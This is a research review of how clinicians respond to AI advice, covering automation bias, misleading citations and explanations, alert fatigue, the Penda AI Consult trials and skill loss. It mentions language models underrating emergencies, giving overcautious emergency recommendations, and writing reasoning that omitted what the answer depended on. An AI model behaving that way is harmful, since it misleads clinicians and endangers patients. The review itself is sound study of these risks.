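Some of the improvement may not be due to CORA. Every physician answered alone first and then with the system, so some may have corrected themselves because they reread the question. Wrong advice can't explain six of the 23 harmful changes, since CORA's advice matched the physician's original, correct answer.

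### Citations and explanations

In Chanda's experiment, references meant for checking answers seem to have helped physicians accept correct advice, but they may also have made wrong advice harder to resist.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

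A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the drug suits this patient. Chanda and colleagues argue that citing such a passage may be more dangerous than citing nothing, because it makes a wrong answer look as if it has been checked.

The figures don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. To test whether the citations had an effect, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer to some physicians with a relevant-looking passage and to others without one. The lower row is also based on only 48 decisions.

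Relying more on answers with a supporting citation was also reasonable. For questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting passage and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A physician who trusted the supported answers would still have had little protection against the 7% or so that were wrong.

Explanations seem to carry a similar risk. Bokov and colleagues report that adding a visual explanation in Jabbour's experiment did not remove the harm from biased advice. They also cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues mention a study in which heatmaps, which highlight the part of an image that influenced the software, made radiologists quicker to defer to both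 right and wrong diagnoses.

Correct AI explanations may help beginners only a little. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Correct explanations may still have helped by an amount too small for the trial to detect.

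Experienced doctors are probably harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice noticeably more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This would also explain why a citation or an explanation can't replace medical knowledge, since readers need some of that knowledge to judge whether the explanation is good.

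### Learning from patients who recover

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice notice over time that their patients' results don't fit it. In two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. An AI system had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physicians saw one patient at a time, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

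The patients' labels made no difference to recovery rates. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

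| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiment 1: gave the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: gave the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients wrongly labelled as having low sensitivity to it, compared with three of the 30 others. The label therefore left about ten more patients untreated. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five patients who would have recovered with treatment did not. In the second experiment, the same behaviour did not harm patients because the drug was useless.

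#### What the physicians could have learned

The treatment rates alone are weak evidence that physicians failed to learn. They cover all 60 patients, including the early ones, whom physicians treated before they had reason to doubt the labels. The ratings are better evidence, because the physicians gave them after seeing every outcome. Even then, they believed the drug worked better for the patients whom the AI had favoured.

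The average rating of 51 for the other patients in the first experiment was probably almost perfect only by coincidence, because physicians gave nearly the same ratings in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect. In both experiments 70% of treated patients recovered, so the physicians may have judged the drug largely by how often treated patients got better and paid little attention to the untreated ones. Psychologists call the resulting mistake an illusion of causality, and it can occur without any AI.

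Following the labels also reduced what a physician could learn. A physician who treats 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive sees only three untreated ones, too few to tell how many would have recovered anyway. Chance can also hide the fact that a label is useless. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more for roughly one physician in three, even though the true rates are equal. These differences go in both directions, so they should mostly cancel out in an average over more than 100 physicians. They could explain why some physicians never realised the labels were useless, but not why the ratings overall favoured the AI.

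Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the system had been tested, and in practice they learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. A real patient would also have a history, other illnesses and perhaps a specialist's letter, any of which might have given the physician grounds to disagree.

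It is also unclear whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. The physicians' general attitude towards AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this system was. In an earlier version of the task, which did not present the labels as AI output, volunteers from the general public behaved in much the same way. People may defer to labels whatever their source. The experiments also had no group that received correct labels, so they can't show how much correct labels would have helped.

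### Ten seconds to decide

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time pressure makes clinicians more likely to accept an answer already on the screen. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

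The AI made the estimates more accurate overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts improved more under time pressure, but that difference could be due to chance.

To identify automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a direct DNA sequencing test. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of this threshold. In 560 estimates made with AI support, experts switched from their own side of the threshold to the AI's 67 times. The switch corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and made a right one wrong in 38 (7% of all AI-supported estimates).

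By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates were closer to the truth on average. Suppose 24% of the cells are tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 8% and then, with the AI, 28%. Her error has shrunk from 16 points to 4, but her estimate is now on the wrong side of the line. The laboratory might then run a test on a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation that would have guided treatment.

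The 7% probably overstates the effect of the AI. Even without advice, experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI advice, so they could not subtract these changes from the 7%.

Time pressure made no difference to how often a right answer became wrong, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but the errors varied so much that, with only 19 cases in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

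There is firmer evidence that rushed experts moved closer to the AI. If *I* is the first estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the final one, then

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Reliance is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who copies it. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

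A reliance of about 0.5 can be reasonable, since it makes sense to average two independent estimates that are equally good. But experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less. Those with more years in the job relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A doctor's confidence when using AI is therefore a poor sign that she has checked its advice.

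A countdown also differs from the pressure of a clinic, where a pathologist has a pile of slides but can spend longer on a difficult one. The experiment provides little evidence about how pathologists work at the end of a long day.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

The physicians in Chanda's experiment all committed to an answer before seeing the advice, as Oppenheim and colleagues recommended, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the system contradicted. Committing first is therefore at best a partial protection. The physicians in Vinas's experiment saw the AI's label before deciding anything, but the two tasks are too different for a comparison to show how much the order mattered.

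In a randomised trial published in 2026 by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a system designed for diagnosing cases jointly with an AI. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then synthesised the two assessments. Bokov and colleagues report that clinicians did better than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

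For average performance, getting advice seems to matter more than when it arrives. Safety could still depend on the timing, because an average can stay the same while the errors change. Suppose that seeing the AI's advice first helps doctors consider five more correct diagnoses per hundred cases but also leads them to follow five more wrong ones. The average score would stay the same, but some patients would be misdiagnosed because their doctors saw the advice first. A trial could detect this if it randomly assigned the timing and reported the cases with wrong advice separately.

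### Good advice that doctors leave out

An earlier trial also found that doctors using an AI did not outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use conventional resources with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six case descriptions. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used the model evidently missed much of its potential benefit.

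The current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised study from April 2026 with 101 American generalist physicians. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to a chat window for GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose, including other AI products. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm.

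Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI than when they didn't. The difference was larger between those who used AI and those who did not, but this second comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it. Even with AI, they scored below the leading models working alone.

Wu and colleagues read the transcripts of 222 cases in which a physician had exchanged at least one message with the AI assistant. Many appropriate recommendations appeared in the chat but not in the physician's plan. If the physicians had added everything the assistant recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than the original plans. They would also have scored higher than the assistant's advice alone, because the physicians had thought of things that the assistant missed.

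Some of these omissions may be undertreatment. Leaving out a recommendation that the physician saw and agreed with would be close to clinical inertia. But the physician may have disagreed with it or thought it too obvious to write down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grading was strict and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors may not consider part of an answer to a specialist question.

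#### When the model's advice is incomplete

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on the same kind of case. Depending on the system, following the advice alone could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to mention a needed action. A physician who assumes such advice is complete would make an omission error.

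Incomplete advice may still be better than none. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following the advice of any of the systems. But a generalist without AI would rarely do nothing, so the comparison with physicians using conventional resources is more useful, and in that comparison the AI helped.

Wu and colleagues judged the physicians mainly by a score that combines two qualities of a plan. Precision is the share of its actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that it includes, with more weight in both for actions that could prevent or cause serious harm. The combined score is

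F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 0.64, as does a plan with 64% for both. The first plan contains little that is wrong but omits half of the needed care, while the second omits less but includes more that the patient should not have. A higher F1 score therefore doesn't show whether AI mainly helped the physicians provide more of the care patients needed or avoid care they didn't need.

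### Why the rates can't be pooled

It would be convenient to average these experiments and say that AI misleads doctors in so many cases per hundred. The 17 correct answers that Chanda's physicians gave up when CORA was wrong show why this fails. The same 17 answers can produce very different rates:

| Share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All decisions | 17 of 736 | 2.3% |
| Decisions with wrong advice | 17 of 92 | 18% |
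| Decisions with wrong advice and a correct first answer | 17 of 48 | 35% |

Rosbach's 7% is a share of all AI-supported estimates, so the comparable figure from Chanda's experiment is 2.3%, not 35%. These two figures still differ for reasons unrelated to the doctors' trust in the AI, because a system that is wrong more often gives doctors more opportunities to be misled.

In Goddard's experiment, family doctors changed 5.2% of prescriptions from right to wrong, more than twice Chanda's 2.3%, but her simulated software was also wrong far more often than CORA. As a share of cases with wrong advice, the two rates are about 17% and 18%. The close match may be a coincidence, given how different the tasks were, but it shows how much the choice of denominator can contribute to an apparent disagreement between studies.

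The experiments also differ in where the wrong advice came from and in how they measured its effect:

| Experiment | Participants | Source of wrong advice | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed ChatGPT suggestions (NEJM Clinician) | 44 physicians | Errors planted by researchers | Score, compared with error-free advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | The model's own errors | Answers before and after advice |
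| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Meaningless labels | Treatment given and rating of the drug |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | The AI's own errors | Estimates two weeks apart |
| Teng and colleagues | 111 medical students | Misleading explanations | Diagnostic accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | 101 physicians | The model's own errors | Combined score for a written plan |

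Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. A researcher who wants clinically significant errors will plant only those, while a model's own errors range from trivial to dangerous. A model also tends to fail on difficult cases, where the doctor is more likely to need help. In Chanda's experiment, physicians working alone were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right but in only 52% of those where it was wrong. An experiment that plants errors at random would miss this connection and might overstate how well doctors catch mistakes in practice.

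Test cases bring further problems. Doctors can't examine the patient, wait a day or ask a colleague, and they know that no one will be harmed. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on diagnostic advice, used only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish it, and its participants were mostly less experienced. It notes that a web-based task may affect doctors differently from a real deployment. They might take less care because nothing is at stake, or more because they know that someone is studying them.

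### Undertreatment and delay

Of these experiments, only the first of the two by Vinas and colleagues directly counted patients who went without an effective treatment because of wrong AI advice. Wu and colleagues came close, because they separated missing actions from harmful ones when they assessed the models and looked at which good suggestions physicians left out, but their main result for the physicians is the combined score.

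The other experiments mainly measured whether an answer or diagnosis was right. This counts missing a pneumonia and diagnosing one in a healthy patient as the same error, although the first leaves a patient without needed antibiotics and the second leads to unnecessary ones. Some of Chanda's questions were about treatment, but the results don't show how often wrong answers meant too little treatment and how often too much.

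None of the experiments measured delays in treatment. Some recorded how long the doctor spent on a case, but not how long a patient would wait for a drug. An invented case usually ends when the doctor submits her answer, so it can't show whether she would have changed her mind the next morning, when the patient was worse. To measure delay, a simulation would need a patient whose condition changes over several hours while the AI's advice remains reassuring, and researchers would need to record when the doctor starts treatment.

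A measure of undertreatment would be easier to add. Researchers could mark each wrong piece of advice in advance as pushing towards too much or too little treatment, and report the two groups separately. Lyell's experiment made a similar distinction, counting dangerous drugs that students prescribed separately from safe drugs that they withheld.

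## Which findings carry over to AI tools in use

Much of the evidence on automation bias and alert fatigue comes from drug alerts, reminders and warning scores, which are far simpler than a language model. The argument for applying it to AI tools is that clinicians using them have the same training and the same shortage of time. If AI advice is also right most of the time, checking it will usually seem a waste of effort, so clinicians will probably check less and miss some of its errors. In experiments on invented cases, doctors abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong AI advice.

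This argument holds only if errors depend mainly on the clinician, but they also depend on how the advice reaches her. Students in Lyell's study tended to follow false alerts, while those in Baysari's were reluctant to follow correct ones, probably in part because the easier response differed between the two programs. An old finding should therefore apply to an AI tool only if the cause of that finding is still present.

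### How a language model differs

A doctor usually has to open a chatbot and ask it something, so it neither interrupts her nor alerts her to a problem she has missed. When asked, it nearly always gives an answer, so she seldom has to work out what a lack of output means.

A language model explains its answer in fluent prose, whereas a drug alert gives only a line or two. The explanation should make the answer easier to check, since a doctor can look for a weak step, but the doctor can find every step plausible and still not know why the model gave that answer. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning justified an answer that depended on information left out of that reasoning.

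A language model also answers almost any question, so a doctor can't easily learn where its knowledge ends. Its errors are harder to foresee than those of a drug interaction checker. A checker that lacks a rule for two drugs misses that pair every time, and a hospital can find the gap and fill it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a language model's errors in Kenyan clinics. The model read "FGC", which the clinician had written for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

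Some of these differences disappear when a hospital builds the same kind of model into its records. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both arrangements with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. In the first version, an officer pressed a button to ask GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for feedback on a visit. The second version, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), sends the notes to the model whenever the officer leaves a field such as diagnosis or medications. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open, and the officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing.

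| Finding from older software | Likely cause | Chatbot opened by choice | Model built into the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less checking | Advice is usually right, and checking takes effort | Present | Present |
| False reassurance | No alert or a low score lowers concern | Possible, when an answer reassures or leaves something out | Present, as a green tick |
| Alert fatigue | Many interruptions, few of them useful | Absent | Present |
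| Harm from blocks | The clinician can't complete a needed order | Absent | Only if the hospital adds a block |
| Missed cases traded against false alarms | Every program that sorts patients needs a cut-off | Present, but hidden in the wording | Present, in the written instructions |

### Less checking

The safety study by Agweyu and colleagues comes closest to showing automation bias with a language model in routine care. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had consulted the first version, comparing the officer's notes before the advice with the advice and the final notes. The model recommended something potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and officers fully or partly adopted the recommendation in 67 of these (58%). They followed beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

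A general habit of sticking to the first plan could explain part of the gap between these two percentages, even if officers trusted bad advice no more than good. Officers made no changes after the advice in 62% of all visits. The researchers audited the 37 cases that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, and most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" this advice by leaving her plan alone, whereas good advice usually required her to change it.

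The study also had no group of visits without the model, so it can't show how many of the 67 errors would have occurred anyway. Follow-up found no patient harmed by these errors.

In 362 visits, officers continued with a potentially harmful plan although the model had given helpful guidance. That is more than five times the number of harmful recommendations they adopted, although the counts don't reflect how serious each case was. Some of these visits may be examples of clinical inertia, if the officer agreed with the advice but didn't act on it. In others, the officer may have lost trust in the tool. Users at Penda said that advice unsuited to local practice, such as recommending a drug the clinic didn't have, made them less confident in it.

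None of these figures measures checking, because notes record what an officer decided but not whether she looked anything up. The best evidence that computer advice reduces checking is therefore still the record of which pages Lyell's students opened.

### False reassurance

A chatbot can reassure explicitly, rather than by giving no warning. In Kenya, the reviewers found serious gaps in reasoning, including unfounded reassurance about an abnormal white blood cell count. In another case, the model didn't mention a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, although an ectopic pregnancy can cause such pain and can be fatal.

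The green tick in AI Consult's second version is closer to older software. The designers wanted to show officers that the program was running, so that they would not have to wonder whether an empty screen meant "no problem" or "no check". But a tick also reassures more explicitly than an empty screen, so an officer who was slightly worried about a patient may stop worrying when it appears.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial of the second version in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, but the researchers report no similar review of its green ticks. A wrong green tick would be the best test of false reassurance, so direct evidence of that effect is missing, even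 though the tool contains its cause.

One result of the trial might reflect false reassurance, though other explanations are at least as likely. Of the patients they assessed, officers with the tool classified 50% as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. The researchers suggest that the model had identified some patients as already having diabetes, so officers no longer counted them as at risk. This would explain the whole gap only if there were about 135 such patients. The gap could also be due to chance, because the researchers made several comparisons of this kind without adjusting for their number.

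### Alert fatigue and tools that nobody opens

A model that interrupts clinicians can tire them as drug alerts can. During testing at Penda, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could raise another red alert before the officer had finished typing. The tool also raised red alerts for so many missing details in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the rule. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians might begin to ignore alerts when the tool raised too many.

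After these corrections, the alerts in the trial were much more accurate than most of the older ones. The panel rated the advice in 918 of the 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. This is a better response than drug interaction alerts get, since doctors override around 80% to 90% of those. Still, officers did not fully follow at least 723 appropriate alerts. The panel judged that officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

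These figures don't establish alert fatigue, because they don't show whether officers responded less over time. An officer may leave out part of the advice even in her first week, for example because the patient can't afford the test. To detect fatigue, the researchers would have to compare responses to similar alerts early and late in the trial.

Other AI tools also seem to have lower override rates than drug alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, gives rates of 12% to 38%. But only four of the studies reported a rate, and teams may have been less likely to publish one if clinicians ignored most of their alerts. A language model might also make another program's alerts more acceptable to clinicians. A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical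 Acceptance* (2026), reports this for a sepsis tool, with no delay in antibiotics.

Clinicians can tire of a tool and stop opening it even if it never interrupts them. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a large emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

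Use also fell within each shift. The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour. A doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift (an invented figure) would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but the hour of the shift is only a proxy for fatigue. The department may have been busier later in the shift, or doctors may have spent the later hours following up patients whose treatment they had already decided. The fall over four weeks needs a separate explanation, perhaps that the system was no longer new.

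Time is a likely reason for both. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Bokov and colleagues cite, GPT-4 helped physicians plan patients' care better but made them slower. SHAKED's doctors kept using it more for radiology consultations, with about three times the odds of use, possibly because they found the answer worth the time.

The study measured whether doctors opened the system, not what they did with its advice, so it doesn't show that tired doctors are safe from automation bias. A tired doctor might open the system less often and also check its advice less when she does. The finding is discouraging for clinical inertia too, because if doctors neglect more problems late in a shift, they will be less likely to use a tool they have to open at the time they most need it.

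Patients in both units spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Harm from blocks

The hard stop in Strom's trial delayed treatment because clinicians couldn't easily complete an order that the patient needed. A chatbot can't block an order. AI Consult's red alert holds up the work until the officer acknowledges it, but she can then continue without anyone's permission. Neither tool can delay treatment the way Strom's hard stop did, so their results don't show what would happen if a hospital let a model block orders.

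Such a block might do less harm than the old kind, because a language model can read a free-text reason and accept an exception that no programmer thought of. It might also stop an order for an equally unforeseen reason, such as a misread abbreviation. Anyone who read the wording of Strom's alert could at least see which exceptions it left out, but nobody can check a language model's exceptions that way.

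### Whether more patients get the treatment they need

In Penda's first large study of AI Consult's second version, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Korom and colleagues also reported that one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per hundred. Together, these figures imply that officers without the tool made a treatment error in roughly 55% of visits.

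That rate is remarkably high for clinics where earlier software and other quality work had raised adherence to certain national guidelines to over 90%. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* argues that the high starting rate and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

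The randomised trial is a better test because its main outcome was what happened to patients. Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group the patient's officer was in. "Treatment failure" included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and a delayed referral. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

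After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the difference between the groups because they were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. Comparing officers within the same clinic is sensible when failure rates differ between clinics, but the result then depends more on the statistical model than it would if the groups had been evenly spread.

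The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. It estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. They tested a tool that ran on a 2024 model. Newer models may give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

Experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in notes written by officers with the tool. However, officers could copy parts of the model's advice into the record, so a better plan in the notes may not mean that the patient received better care. The same doubt applies to any study that judges treatment from the notes alone. Copying may also help explain why better notes didn't lead to a detectable improvement in outcomes.

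#### High blood pressure again

The trial's hypertension figures are the most directly relevant to clinical inertia. Officers newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the other group. Of these newly diagnosed patients, 23 of 132 (17.4%) in the AI group started treatment, compared with 36 of 153 (23.5%) in the other group. Both differences could be due to chance, and the numbers are too small to rule out either a useful increase or a substantial decrease in treatment.

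The low rates in both groups may not all be due to inertia, since some officers may have been waiting for a second reading. Most patients in the trial had come with a fever or an infection, so their blood pressure was secondary, as it was for the woman with the sore knee. Still, the model processed the notes at every visit without being prompted, and there is no sign that this led officers to start treatment more often.

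AI has had more success when it selected patients for a particular action. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, includes a study of 20,506 patients by Manz and colleagues. A machine-learning model prompted clinicians to talk with patients about serious illness, which is easy to put off. The share of patients with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. This gain of about 10 percentage points exceeds the average of 5.8 for older prompts, although more than 86% of patients still had no documented conversation. Because the prompt itself resembled an ordinary reminder, the study supports the view that the older evidence carries over and that reminders can still reduce inertia when a statistical model selects the patients.

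Some studies in live settings also report faster emergency treatment. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes real-time detection of heart attacks that shortened the time until doctors opened the blocked artery. Only eight of the review's 20 studies took place in live or prospective settings, and most were single-centre studies.

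A Temple University study was designed to test whether machine learning reduces clinical inertia in hypertension by comparing how primary care clinicians manage uncontrolled blood pressure with and without information from an algorithm. DecenTrialz's listing, *Machine Learning to Reduce Hypertension Treatment Clinical Inertia*, gives a planned enrolment of 50 and an end date of July 2025. When last updated in April 2025, the listing showed the study as not yet recruiting, so it provides no evidence for or against such tools.

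### When the model itself underrates urgency

An AI tool can delay treatment by setting its own cut-off in the wrong place. Deciding to treat requires an estimate of how likely the illness is and a judgement about which mistake would be worse. A standard rule in decision theory puts the treatment threshold at

*p*\* = harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm is what treatment costs a patient without the illness, and benefit is what it gains for a patient who has it. If the benefit of antibiotics for pneumonia is nine times the harm of giving them needlessly, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

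Suppose a model correctly puts a woman's risk of pneumonia at 27% but labels this "low" and advises her doctor to wait. The advice is wrong, but a doctor who checked it against her record would find no mistake, because the error lies in how the model weighed the risk. With a warning score, a hospital can at least see that the cut-off is 5 and debate it. In AI Consult, the cut-off depends on written definitions and examples of red, yellow and green cases, and on how the model interprets them.

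Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether models move their cut-off when told which mistake is worse. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. They also told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, with ratios of up to 20 to 1. A model should answer "high" more often as missed cases are given more weight, and less often as false alarms are.

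The models' internal data separated women who developed diabetes from those who did not about as well as standard statistical methods, with an area under the curve of about 0.83. But the models mostly failed to adjust their answers correctly to how serious each kind of mistake was said to be. Liu and colleagues tried three wordings on each model, and the answers moved in the right direction for both kinds of mistake, and in a consistent order, in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. A larger number often moved the answers the same way whichever mistake it described.

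The experiment used fairly old, freely available models and concerned diabetes within five years rather than immediate emergencies, so it doesn't show that current models underrate urgency. A hospital still has reason to test the effect of adding a sentence such as "missing an emergency is far worse than a false alarm", because the sentence may not shift the advice as intended.

More direct evidence comes from a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. According to Liu and colleagues, the system underrated the urgency of invented emergencies, including respiratory failure and a dangerous complication of diabetes, in up to 52% of cases. That figure is the worst result, not the average. The consequences depend on who reads the advice. A patient at home might decide not to go to hospital. A nurse at the bedside can see that the patient is struggling to breathe, so if she defers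 to the advice anyway, she adds her own error to the model's.

Language models don't always err in this direction. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and Kornblith, 2024) found that two earlier models were too cautious with emergency department cases. Overcaution leads to needless tests and admissions, and eventually clinicians stop listening to the model's advice. Since the direction of error can differ between models and tasks, a hospital can't assume that a new version will make the same kind of mistake as the one it replaces.

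### Loss of unaided skill

A clinician who uses AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. Patients could then go untreated even when the program is switched off. This differs from automation bias, in which the clinician may still have the skill but doesn't use it.

Agweyu and colleagues raise this possibility for their own tool and cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. AI can mark possible growths on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues followed endoscopists at several centres and treat loss of skill after exposure to AI as a real risk. Because the study was observational, a change in the endoscopists' unaided performance could also come from a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to AI's help may look less carefully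 without it, and might recover within a week.

Finding growths on a video also takes a different skill from deciding whether to start a drug. An endoscopist practises the same visual search many times a day, and the AI takes over part of it each time. A family doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot about a rare disease has little opportunity to lose a skill she seldom used before.

Whether skill loss outweighs the benefit of AI depends partly on how often the tool is unavailable. Suppose a doctor used to find 80 of every 100 cases and finds 90 with AI, but after a year finds only 74 without it. (The figures are invented.) If the tool is unavailable for a share *u* of her patients, she finds more cases than before as long as

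10 × (1 − *u*) > 6 × *u*,

or until *u* reaches about 63%. A hospital with rare breakdowns would be far below that. But the calculation assumes that she finds 90 cases with AI indefinitely. If the 90 depends on her catching the program's mistakes, losing her own skill will lower that number too.

Using an AI tool might also improve a clinician's skill. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first result was red fell from 45% to 35%. The paper interprets this as officers learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The officers may have learned something narrower, such as entering vital signs before moving to the next field, because a missing vital sign triggered a red alert. To find out, Penda would have to switch the tool off for some long-term users and compare their decisions with those of officers who had never had it.

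## What makes a clinician's check effective

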